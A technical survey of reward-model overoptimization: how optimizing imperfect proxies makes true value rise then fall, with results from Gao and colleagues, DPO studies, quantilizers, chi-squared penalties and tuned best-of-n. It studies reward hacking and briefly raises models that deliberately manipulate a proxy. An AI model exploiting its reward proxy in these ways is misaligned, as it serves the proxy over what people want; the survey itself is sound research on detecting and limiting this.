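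However small the limit on the number of bits, some proxy within it makes the agent better than the defaults at some positive λ. The only condition is that some default policies may turn out better than others. The proof uses a very noisy proxy, ηV plus normal noise, where η is close to zero. As λ rises from zero, V at first rises at a rate of η times its average variance among the default policies.

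Suppose two default policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.01. If η is 0.1, then V starts at 0.5 and initially rises by 0.001 per unit of λ. The theorem guarantees that a gain exists, so a little optimization can be useful even when full optimization is hopeless, but it doesn't guarantee that the gain is large or that anyone can tell when to stop.

### Unrelated is not the same as malicious

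In November, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, turned to the question of how bad an outcome must be to count as a catastrophe. Many theoretical papers measure an agent's shortfall from the best possible result, which cannot separate a mild disappointment from a disaster. The new paper uses three other reference points:

- Baseline value is what people get if nobody deploys the agent. Anything lower is harmful.
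- Orthogonal value is what they get from a course of events unrelated to their preferences. To make this precise, the authors use the random sequence of states that is independent of the true goal and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe.
- Worst-case value is what an agent achieves if it knows people's preferences and tries to violate them as much as possible.

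A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but nobody would call that a catastrophe. The definition therefore has degrees. Performance is η-catastrophic if it is no higher than

$$\eta \, V_{\text{orthogonal}} + (1 - \eta) \, V_{\text{baseline}}.$$

At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits of past human effort and of any effort people would have made later.

The paper calculates the first two values for a 48-by-48 grid world with one desirable and one undesirable location, both placed at random. People have already moved the state close to the desirable location and will keep moving it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting position and 3.7 from further improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0, because a path that ignores both locations is as likely to pass near one as the other. Performance of 3.9 or less would be 0.5-catastrophic.

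Their more vivid example is the building game Minecraft. A player with a phobia of spiders has spent a long time building a beautiful city, so the worst possible world is a city in which every building looks like a giant spider. Replacing the whole world with randomly chosen blocks would destroy the city, which is a catastrophe for the player, but would almost certainly create no giant spiders. A world of empty air would give the same result. Python code for the random world needs only about 12 characters, and the authors argue that no program that short could describe either a good city or a spider city.

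Marklund and colleagues think this middle level fits the usual worry about misaligned AI better than the worst case does. They compare it to people cutting down a rainforest without intending to harm the animals. The result is terrible for the animals, but probably much better than deliberate torture would be. An agent that is indifferent to what people want has no reason to seek out the rare states that people hate most.

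This is an argument from analogy, not a theorem about where misaligned agents end up. An early version of the March paper defined the middle level as the value achieved by a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal. A later version dropped that definition because it depended on what such an agent would actually do. The new definition describes only a level of performance and leaves open whether a given agent reaches it.

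The argument is persuasive for an objective unrelated to human preferences, but designers don't use such objectives. A reward model that learned to penalize spider cities must contain some information about what they look like. If training gave that feature the wrong sign, a search for high scores would lead to spider cities, however hard it is to describe a giant spider in 12 characters. Partial knowledge of what people want usually helps, but it also makes some worse-than-random outcomes easier to reach by mistake.

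### Can an honest mistake lead to the very worst outcome?

Cross and colleagues show that stronger optimization of a proxy can approach worst-case selection. In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The proxy matches the true goal in three of the four possible states and is wrong only about the fourth, in which the trains crash.

| State | V | Proxy |
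|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1.0 |

When a proxy rates the worst state, such as a crash, above all others, an optimizer picks it, just as an adversary would. Cross and colleagues prove that overvaluing that one state is enough to cause this whenever the number of states is finite and people consider none of them perfect. If people do consider some states perfect, a proxy on the same scale from 0 to 1 generally also has to undervalue all of those.

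They also consider a continuous world, in which developers test the proxy on random states and accept it only if large errors are sufficiently rare. Some proxy will pass the test, however strict it is, and still lead to the worst state when optimized. The researchers construct such a proxy by adding a very narrow spike where V is lowest. Random testing will almost never land on the spike, but a strong enough optimizer will find it.

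These proofs establish that such proxies exist, but the researchers state explicitly that the proofs don't show how often training produces them. The researchers describe the spike as unnatural and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. There is no particular reason for a typical mistake to fall on the worst state of the world, and if the spike were anywhere else, the optimizer would go there instead.

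These models show that proxies this bad exist, but to estimate how likely they are, we would need to know which proxies training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simple proxies are more likely. The estimate then depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and a suitable choice of language can make any given proxy as likely or unlikely as you want. An optimizer with no malice can therefore reach the malicious level, but none of these models gives a reason to expect that by default.

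## What did the reward-model overoptimization experiments find?

Finding out which proxies training tends to produce requires training some and optimizing them, which Gao and colleagues did at OpenAI in 2022. As they optimized the proxies harder, their stand-in for V first rose and then fell, along curves regular enough to describe with two constants each. This was the founding measurement of overoptimization, the range of optimization pressure in which the proxy score still rises while the true goal falls. Their models belong to the GPT-3 generation and are tiny by current standards, so the results are not an estimate for present systems.

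### A reward model in place of people

The team used a second reward model in place of people, both to supply the preferences for training the proxy and to judge the results as the proxy was optimized to different degrees. Human judgements would have been ideal, but the experiment needed far too many of them, because the effects are small and fitting a curve requires many points. The second model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3. Its score is called the gold reward and stands in for V.

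A GPT-3 model trained to imitate human-written answers generated pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, with no random noise. The team set aside 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized against each proxy using best-of-n sampling and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty.

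The researchers then shifted the scores so that the unoptimized model's answers average 0, and scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation better than the unoptimized model's average answer.

This design leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want. In the discussion of their post about the paper, Gao and colleagues listed three gaps in real RLHF. The reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar text, it doesn't capture its training data perfectly, and the data doesn't perfectly reflect what people intend. The experiment covers only the first two. They write in the post that the third plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

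### Two fitted curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-n sampling, the average gold reward closely followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and from one proxy to another. (This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty, which is usually written with the same letter.) In terms of the KL divergence K, the best-of-n curve is α√K − βK. The gain grows with the square root of K and the loss grows in proportion to K, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain for any positive β.

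The team found these formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite at zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes this, but that version predicted the later part of the curve much worse.

A hump-shaped curve is usually easy to fit when you can choose the formula freely, so the best evidence for the best-of-n formula is that it predicted new data. The team chose the formula after seeing data for only up to 1,000 draws, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 draws, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold reward well. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the early part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, which is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

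The proxy scores kept rising, roughly in a straight line in d, but the team never found a formula that predicted them satisfactorily.

### Where the gain peaks and where it runs out

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) The curve returns to zero, the level of the unoptimized model, at d = α/β. This is twice the value of d at the peak, so the KL divergence is four times as large.

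If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gold reward is x(2 − x) times its peak value, whatever α and β are. For example, if the gold reward peaks at 3 nats (about 54 draws), it returns to its starting level at 12 nats (about 440,000 draws).

| Draws | KL (nats) | Gold reward, as a share of its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 95% |
| 54 | 3.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 84% |
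| 60,000 | 10.0 | 32% |
| 440,000 | 12.0 | 0% |
| 1.3 billion | 20.0 | −150% |

In this example, a user who draws 16 answers gets nearly all of the possible benefit, and one who draws 1,000 does slightly worse with about sixty times as many answers. The last two rows are beyond the range the team measured. For the score to return to its starting level within 60,000 draws, it has to peak at about 32 draws or earlier.

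For reinforcement learning, the curve's slope is α − β − β log d, so it peaks when log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero when log d = α/β, at about 2.7 (e) times the peak's d, or 7.4 (e²) times its KL divergence. At x times the peak's d, the share of the peak gain remaining is x(1 − log x). At four times the peak's KL divergence, where x = 2, the reinforcement learning curve still has 61 percent of its peak gain, while the best-of-n curve has lost all of its gain.

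Reinforcement learning uses up KL much faster than best-of-n does, so this doesn't show that it is gentler. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but reached a higher peak gold score.

### Larger proxies, more data and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards, and their β was smaller for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the team could use the same α for every proxy size, so size affected the gold reward only through β. Small changes in β can move the reinforcement learning peak a long way because its position depends exponentially on β. In an invented example with α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79.

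Training proxies on more comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimizing them achieved little. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold reward, but training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. The constants changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size, and the paper gives no explicit law for how they depend on data (Aouad and colleagues proposed one in 2026).

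The team also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whether they reached that loss with a larger model or more data, but found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could predict overoptimization from a test on ordinary answers. That would be surprising, because good performance on ordinary answers guarantees little about performance on rare ones.

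The researchers tested whether a larger policy exploits a proxy faster by optimizing a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter model against the same small proxy. The larger model wrote better answers from the start and gained less from optimization. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both models, and the gap between proxy score and gold reward was also almost the same. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

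The experiments suggest that RLHF may work like updating a prior belief. A larger model would then start with a better prior, but the update would be no stronger. However, the experiments tested only two model sizes, too few to establish a trend, and both models were far too weak to show what a very capable one would do.

### A KL penalty acted like early stopping

Most runs used no KL penalty. When the team added penalties of different strengths, a penalized model that settled at a given KL divergence had about the same gold reward as an unpenalized model that passed through that divergence during training. In this setting, then, the penalty improved the gold reward no more than stopping early would have.

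At the same KL divergence, however, penalized models scored higher on the proxy without scoring higher on the gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was larger. A reader of Gao and colleagues' post found this shocking because it implied that the two kinds of training produce different models that the gold reward happens to rate equally. The reader argued that the gold scores should differ if the proxy is large enough and has enough data, since the score on a proxy that closely approximates the gold reward can't rise much unless the gold score rises too.

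The researchers guessed that penalized runs need many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, and that something odd happens during the extra steps. They said they were less confident in their finding about KL penalties than in their other findings because it was sensitive to the training settings, so it is poor evidence that the penalties are useless in general.

### Does a downturn reveal its cause?

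Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart, and they attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart.

The interpretation of α works in the simplest case. Suppose V and the error are independent and normal, each with variance 1, and the policy is the best possible one for the proxy at each KL divergence. The proxy score then rises as 2d and V rises as d, so α is 1 and β is 0. The regressional effect accounts for the entire difference between the two slopes. But other kinds of error can also lower α. For example, if informative answers are both longer and better, a proxy may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces padding. This is causal Goodhart, and the researchers acknowledge that it would look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

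They explain β as the result of optimization moving the model's answers away from the ones the proxy was trained on. Their example is again length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may reward length without limit, even though extra length stops helping at some point. They had seen optimized models write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable. If extra length only stopped helping, though, the gold reward would level off. For it to fall, the extra length has to make answers worse or crowd out something useful.

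#### What the downturn rules out

Error that is independent of V can't produce a downturn if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for normal, Laplace and uniform errors. Under these conditions, the odds that a candidate has a high V rather than a low one never fall as its score rises.

We still can't tell from the rise and fall in V alone which mechanism caused it. V would rise and then fall back if the error were independent and heavy-tailed, if it were normal but had a wider spread on bad answers, or if the relation between the proxy and V changed once the text became unusual enough.

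How far the gold reward falls would be more informative. Independent error can't push average V below its starting level, whatever the shape of its tail, so a gold reward that reliably fell below that level would rule out every explanation based on independent error. A decline that stops above that level is compatible with all three mechanisms.

Kwa and colleagues lean toward the view that error and V are dependent. They suggest that optimizing a policy for high error may bring out features that the proxy rewards but the true goal penalizes. They also ask whether developers could build reward models whose errors are independent of human preferences, so that answers with large errors would be no worse than others.

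Unfamiliar text is also a less straightforward explanation for best-of-n than for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can train a model to write things that the original model practically never would, whereas best-of-n only selects among the original model's own answers. The answers that a large search selects are still rare, so the proxy was trained on very few examples of them, even though they come from the same distribution. The 90,000 training comparisons contain at most 180,000 answers, of which only about 180 would be in the top 1/1,000 for their prompt and about three in the top 1/60,000.

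One commenter doubted that Goodhart effects separate as neatly as the two constants suggest. Gao and colleagues replied that they could cleanly separate at least the part of regressional Goodhart that fits the simple noise model, but agreed that the rest was "a bit blurry". That seems about right, because the downturn shows that the relation between proxy and gold reward has reversed, which is extremal Goodhart in the broad sense, but β measures only how quickly this happens and doesn't identify the cause.

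#### A prediction about retraining

Their interpretation does lead to a prediction. Developers often collect new preferences during training and build a new reward model, so that the proxy learns about the answers the model now writes. Suppose training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same α and β in each round. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

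Retraining adds βd log k and leaves the α term unchanged, so the authors interpret it as reducing extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. The formula also puts the peak k times as far out and makes it k times as high, because each round can rise to a full peak before the next begins. This can't continue indefinitely, and the authors expect the formula to fail when k is large. They did not test the prediction in this paper.

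#### Other shapes are possible

The true reward can keep rising under stronger selection even when the proxy is imperfect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so drawing more answers never lowers the true reward of the one selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible patterns under stronger selection: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

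The rise and fall has nevertheless appeared in other settings. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for reinforcement learning with rewards based on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions unlike those used in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

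### The same hump without a separate reward model

Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train a language model directly on preferences. DPO takes the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward. The model's implicit reward for an answer is then the logarithm of how much more likely that answer has become. DPO trains the model to make this reward higher for the preferred answer in each pair than for the rejected one. No separate reward model scores new answers during training, so there is no obvious proxy to exploit.

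In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found the same hump. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths each. In place of the gold reward, they used a win rate, which measured how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

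For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved further from where they started. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately. The largest model overoptimized less, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. Correcting for summary length, which these methods tend to inflate, changed the curve, but the win rate still rose and then fell.

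Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. The gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL under the first formula and at four times under the second, so a good fit near the peak is a poor basis for predicting what happens far beyond it.

#### Why does it happen?

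Rafailov and colleagues argue that preference data constrains these methods far too little. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody compares either with the third. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the first two answers' probabilities, so it is lowest whenever they are equally likely. A model can therefore reach the lowest loss by giving each of them 50 percent, or by giving each of them 1 percent and the untested third answer 98 percent.

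To test whether training goes wrong in this way, they built a toy problem in which a small network chooses a path through a branching tree. The network first imitated three example paths, then learned from a single preference between two of them. With each of the three methods, it came to give substantial probability to paths that were not in the data, while the two paths in the preference pair tended to become less likely.

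Probability moves to the untested answers because nothing in the data prevents it, and those answers could be good, useless or harmful. This differs from a search that finds the most overrated answer. The resulting hump can still look just like the one from best-of-n, which is another reason not to infer a mechanism from the shape of a curve.

### What the averages show about exploits

The paper by Gao and colleagues contains one set of answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

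| Draws | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling reply about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used to stir or move liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Ten draws were enough to find the right answer, but further draws replaced it with wrong answers that the proxy scored higher. The tornado answer is clearly overrated, though it is silly rather than harmful. The gold reward rises, falls and rises again in this example, and the smooth hump appears only after averaging over many questions. The gold model, which stands in for V, also scores the pothole above the sponge, the same kind of mistake the experiment was meant to measure.

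Over the range the team measured, the average gold reward declined smoothly. Wherever it is above zero, the selected answers are still better on average than unselected ones. If gold rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, an adversary who picked the worst of 1,000 answers would get about −3.2 on average. Optimizing the proxy therefore gave much better answers than worst-case selection would, at least while the average gold reward stayed above zero.

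The researchers note that the β term in their formula implies an unbounded loss in the limit of optimization, but they didn't observe one. If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, and the gold reward can't fall below that of the worst. As the number of draws grows, best-of-n eventually returns the answer with the highest proxy score, so the curve must level off at that answer's gold reward. The measurements at 60,000 draws don't determine what that reward is. Win rates in the DPO experiments can't fall below 0 percent, so a formula that falls without limit must eventually fail there too.

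A smooth average can also hide serious failures. A drop of 0.2 in gold reward could mean that every answer got slightly worse, or that one answer in twenty got worse by 4 standard deviations while the rest stayed the same. And if the model writes a disastrous exploit once in a million answers, a sample of 60,000 has only about a 6 percent chance of containing one.

Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that their scaling laws may not hold for models that can do this.

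## What moves the point at which more optimization starts to hurt?

In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, a larger proxy or more preference data allowed more optimization before the gold reward began to fall, but they found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. If the proxy is trained on M comparisons and the KL budget is K, they find that the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Most other work takes the proxy as given and tries to limit how hard a system optimizes it.

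### How much optimization can the data support?

In their model, the true reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a candidate answer with probability p. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor which prompt will come up. A policy then sees the results and the prompt, and picks a candidate. If Δ is its gain in average V over the base policy, then

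$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

The limit from K comes from the same inequality that bounds how much error a shift of K nats can add. The limit from M comes from counting the responses that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of those are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons give no information about the other candidates, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore at best pick the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the highest of m such draws averages at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean.

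To show that a policy can come close to this limit, the researchers take √(2M) responses and compare every pair once. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses completely. The policy then draws about e^K of the ranked responses at random and returns the best one. Its gain is close to the formula above with log(p√(2M)) in place of log(1 + 2pM). Since log √M is half of log M, the two gains differ by a factor of at most about √2 when M is large. Random annotator errors don't change the form of the law, but it may take more comparisons before the law applies.

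The table assumes that p is 1 in 100 for illustration. The useful budget is log(1 + 2pM), because a larger K no longer raises the limit.

| Comparisons | Useful budget (nats) | Best-of-n with that KL | Limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 34 draws | 2.3σ |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 330 draws | 3.1σ |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 16,000 draws | 4.2σ |
| 600,000 | 9.4 | 33,000 draws | 4.3σ |

Doubling the data adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the useful budget, however much data there already is. This justifies drawing twice as many answers, but the last doubling in the table raises the limit on the gain by only 4 percent. Doubling the gain would require raising the number of relevant comparisons to the fourth power.

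The model explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it would fall. In the proof, a response's proxy score is its expected true reward, V, given the comparisons. The average V of the responses the policy picks therefore equals their average proxy score, so a larger budget can't reduce it. For average V to fall, the proxy must overrate some responses compared with the best estimate the data would support.

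### What the experiment measured

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. It labeled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 300,000 comparisons in total. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy then chose from up to 8,192 answers (8 nats) to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward its choices reached at any number of answers.

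For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2 percent of the variance in these peaks. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80 and 57 percent, so returns to data clearly diminish fast. The evidence for √(log M) specifically is weaker, because log M alone explained 99.0 percent. Log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, so the two curves have nearly the same shape over that range. When the researchers added noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, statistical tests favored √(log M).

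Aouad and colleagues report how high the gold reward peaked, but not whether it then fell or levelled off. They also don't report whether the peak moved out by 0.7 nats with each doubling, so that figure comes from the theory and wasn't measured. If a proxy was still improving at 8,192 draws, its recorded peak only marks the end of the range tested.

The fit is also somewhat surprising, because every answer in the test was new to the proxy. In the theoretical model, nothing can be learned about a response that was never compared, except that p loosely represents overlap between prompts. Real reward models generalize to new text, so the experiment supports the shape of the law more than the explanation for it.

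### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of limit, called a quantilizer. It uses threshold selection, with the cutoff set to keep a fixed top fraction q of the base distribution by proxy score, and picks at random from what remains. When the base distribution is what people would do, the result is a compromise between a human and a maximizer, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). A plan to reduce cancer deaths by giving people some other fatal disease might score well, but people would almost never choose it, so this quantilizer would rarely choose it either.

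A quantilizer makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm from picking at random from the top tenth is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution. Best-of-n has the same kind of cap, with n in place of 1/q, but it reaches a lower average percentile of proxy score under the same cap. Best-of-100 averages the 99.0th percentile, while a random pick from the top hundredth averages the 99.5th.

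Taylor proved that no rule with the same cap on how much it multiplies any action's probability can do better on the proxy than a quantilizer. The cap matters because an adversary who could put the harm anywhere, subject to a fixed average under the base distribution, would put it all on the action whose probability had grown by the largest factor. A quantilizer multiplies the probability of every action above the cutoff by the same factor, so none of these actions is a better target than the others.

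Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined what this guarantee requires. Suppose the proxy overrates the base distribution's actions by at most k on average, and never underrates any action by more than c. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[U] - \frac{k}{q} - \frac{(1-q)\,c}{q},$$

where both averages are over the quantilizer's choices. Let q = 0.1 and k = 0.01, and suppose the top tenth averages 0.9 on the proxy. If the proxy never underrates anything, V is guaranteed to average at least 0.8. If it can underrate actions by 0.1, the guarantee falls to −0.1, which is useless on a scale from 0 to 1. Underrated actions pull the average error down, so they can hide a few that the proxy badly overrates. When errors have no limit in either direction, only plain imitation of the base distribution keeps a guarantee.

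Carey also tried quantilizers on three simple control tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned its proxy reward for being far to the right, so the maximizer parked on the right-hand hill. The maximizers exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved higher V. However, only one quantilizer clearly outperformed imitation, by copying the top 1 percent of 3,835 demonstrations of a hopping robot. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including video pinball, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. The small sample may partly explain the pinball result, since the top 1 percent of 380 games is only about four.

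A quantilizer needs a base distribution that is fairly safe and already contains good actions. Even when the proxy is correct, it achieves only the average of the top fraction and gives up any gains beyond that. MIRI notes that it also does poorly when it acts repeatedly. If it makes ten decisions with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10 billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

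### Stopping before a step can lower V

Early stopping is another option when training improves a policy in steps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies. With finitely many states and actions, the achievable occupancy measures form a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces.

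Suppose we know that the directions in which the proxy and V rise fastest in this space are at most θ apart. A step raises V if it is less than 90° from V's direction, so any step less than 90° − θ from the proxy's direction must raise V. If we stop training before the first step that would break this limit, V will rise at every step.

For example, let θ be 30°, which makes the limit 60°. At first the policy can move straight in the proxy's direction. When it reaches a face of the polytope, it has to slide along the face, perhaps at 50° to the proxy's direction. That is at most 80° from V's direction, so V still rises. If the next face forces a slide at 70°, the angle to V's direction could be anything from 40° to 100°, so training stops because V might fall.

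This guarantee requires only a starting policy and a known θ, not a safe base distribution. But θ describes how wrong the proxy is across all states, including ones nobody has tested, so knowing it may be as hard as fixing the proxy. Stopping under this rule also gives up any further gain, which in the example could be large if the true angle was 40°. A language model can produce far too many texts for anyone to write down its occupancy measure, so the method is mostly useful for small environments.

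### Why a chi-squared penalty is stricter than KL

A KL penalty can fail completely under heavy-tailed error, and it can be too permissive even when all scores are bounded. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, showed that it is too weak to prevent overoptimization in training on preferences. They replaced it with a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which needs only a one-line change to DPO. For a new distribution P and a base distribution Q, this divergence is

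$$D_{\chi^2}(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[\left(\frac{P}{Q} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

KL depends on the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become, while chi-squared depends on the square. The difference is large for rare exploits, such as the earlier example that the base model writes once in 10,000 answers, if we set each limit so that best-of-100 just satisfies it.

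| Limit | Highest possible rate of the exploit |
|---|---|
| No answer more than 100 times likelier | 1% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 24.6 | 7% |
| KL divergence of 3.6 nats | 47% |

In 2025 Huang and colleagues applied the same penalty to selecting answers, without any training. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each answer's base probability by (U − λ)/β, or by zero if U is below λ, where U is the answer's score, β is the strength of the penalty, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If λ is 0.4, the multiplier for an answer that scores 1 is 6 times the multiplier for one that scores 0.5. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, it would be about 150 times as large.

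Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, estimates λ from one batch of answers, then accepts each answer in a second batch with a probability proportional to its weight. With the right β, the algorithm's shortfall from a good policy is about √(C·ε²), where ε² is the proxy's mean squared error and C measures how well the base model covers the good policy's answers. Up to constants, no method can guarantee a smaller shortfall. Best-of-n with the best possible n guarantees only about the cube root of C·ε². If C = 16 and ε² = 0.0001, the shortfall is 0.04 for InferenceTimePessimism and 0.12 for best-of-n, ignoring constants and logarithms.

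Drawing more answers can't push the new method below its guaranteed level. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the new method's accuracy did not fall. But the proxy scores of the answers the new method selects stop improving after a point, even if the proxy is right. The best β also depends on C and ε², which developers usually don't know, so they have to tune β.

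### Is tuned best-of-n already good enough?

In March 2026 Sriraman and Block argued that best-of-n looks worse than it should in this comparison because Huang and colleagues measure the loss in average V. Sriraman and Block found that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal when measured by win rate against the base model's answers. They also pointed out that in the earlier experiments, well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the chi-squared method or needed fewer samples.

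To remove the remaining danger from a large n, they propose a variant that penalizes only the part of an answer's probability that exceeds m times its base rate. They prove that the optimal policy then picks at random from the top 1/m of answers by proxy score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/m. A developer can approximate this by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/m. With m fixed, drawing more answers makes the cutoff more accurate without adding optimization pressure, as it would in best-of-n.

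Strong selection looks less attractive when performance is measured by win rate. If the proxy ranked every pair correctly, picking from the top tenth would win 95 percent of comparisons, and picking from the top hundredth would win 99.5 percent. The possible loss from ranking errors grows in proportion to m, so it is ten times as large for the top hundredth as for the top tenth. A developer who cares about the win rate therefore has little reason to go beyond the top tenth or so.

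But the win rate counts an answer that is slightly worse than its rival the same as one that gets somebody killed. Sriraman and Block's result is a good reason to keep using best-of-n for ordinary chatbot answers, where people mostly compare outputs in pairs, but it isn't evidence that the method is safe when rare answers can be disastrous. The result also assumes that the good policy seldom gives answers that the base model very rarely writes. The variant, like any quantilizer, gives up whatever the single best answer would have added.

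### Finding the peak with true scores

A developer who can measure V on some answers can look for the turning point directly. Khalaf and colleagues do this with HedgeTune, an algorithm that uses a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores. It works out how V depends on an answer's percentile by proxy score, then finds the n beyond which further increases stop helping.

Suppose the average V at percentile u, measured from 0 to 1, is u − u¹⁰⁰. V rises with the proxy for most of the range, then collapses to zero at the very top. Since the average of uᵃ under best-of-n is n/(n + a), the average V is

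$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+100}.$$

This is 0.49 with one draw, peaks at 0.82 with ten, then falls back to 0.49 with 100 and to 0.09 with 1,000. To find the peak, we need true scores near the top of the ranking, but a calibration set of 100 answers would contain only about one from the top percentile.

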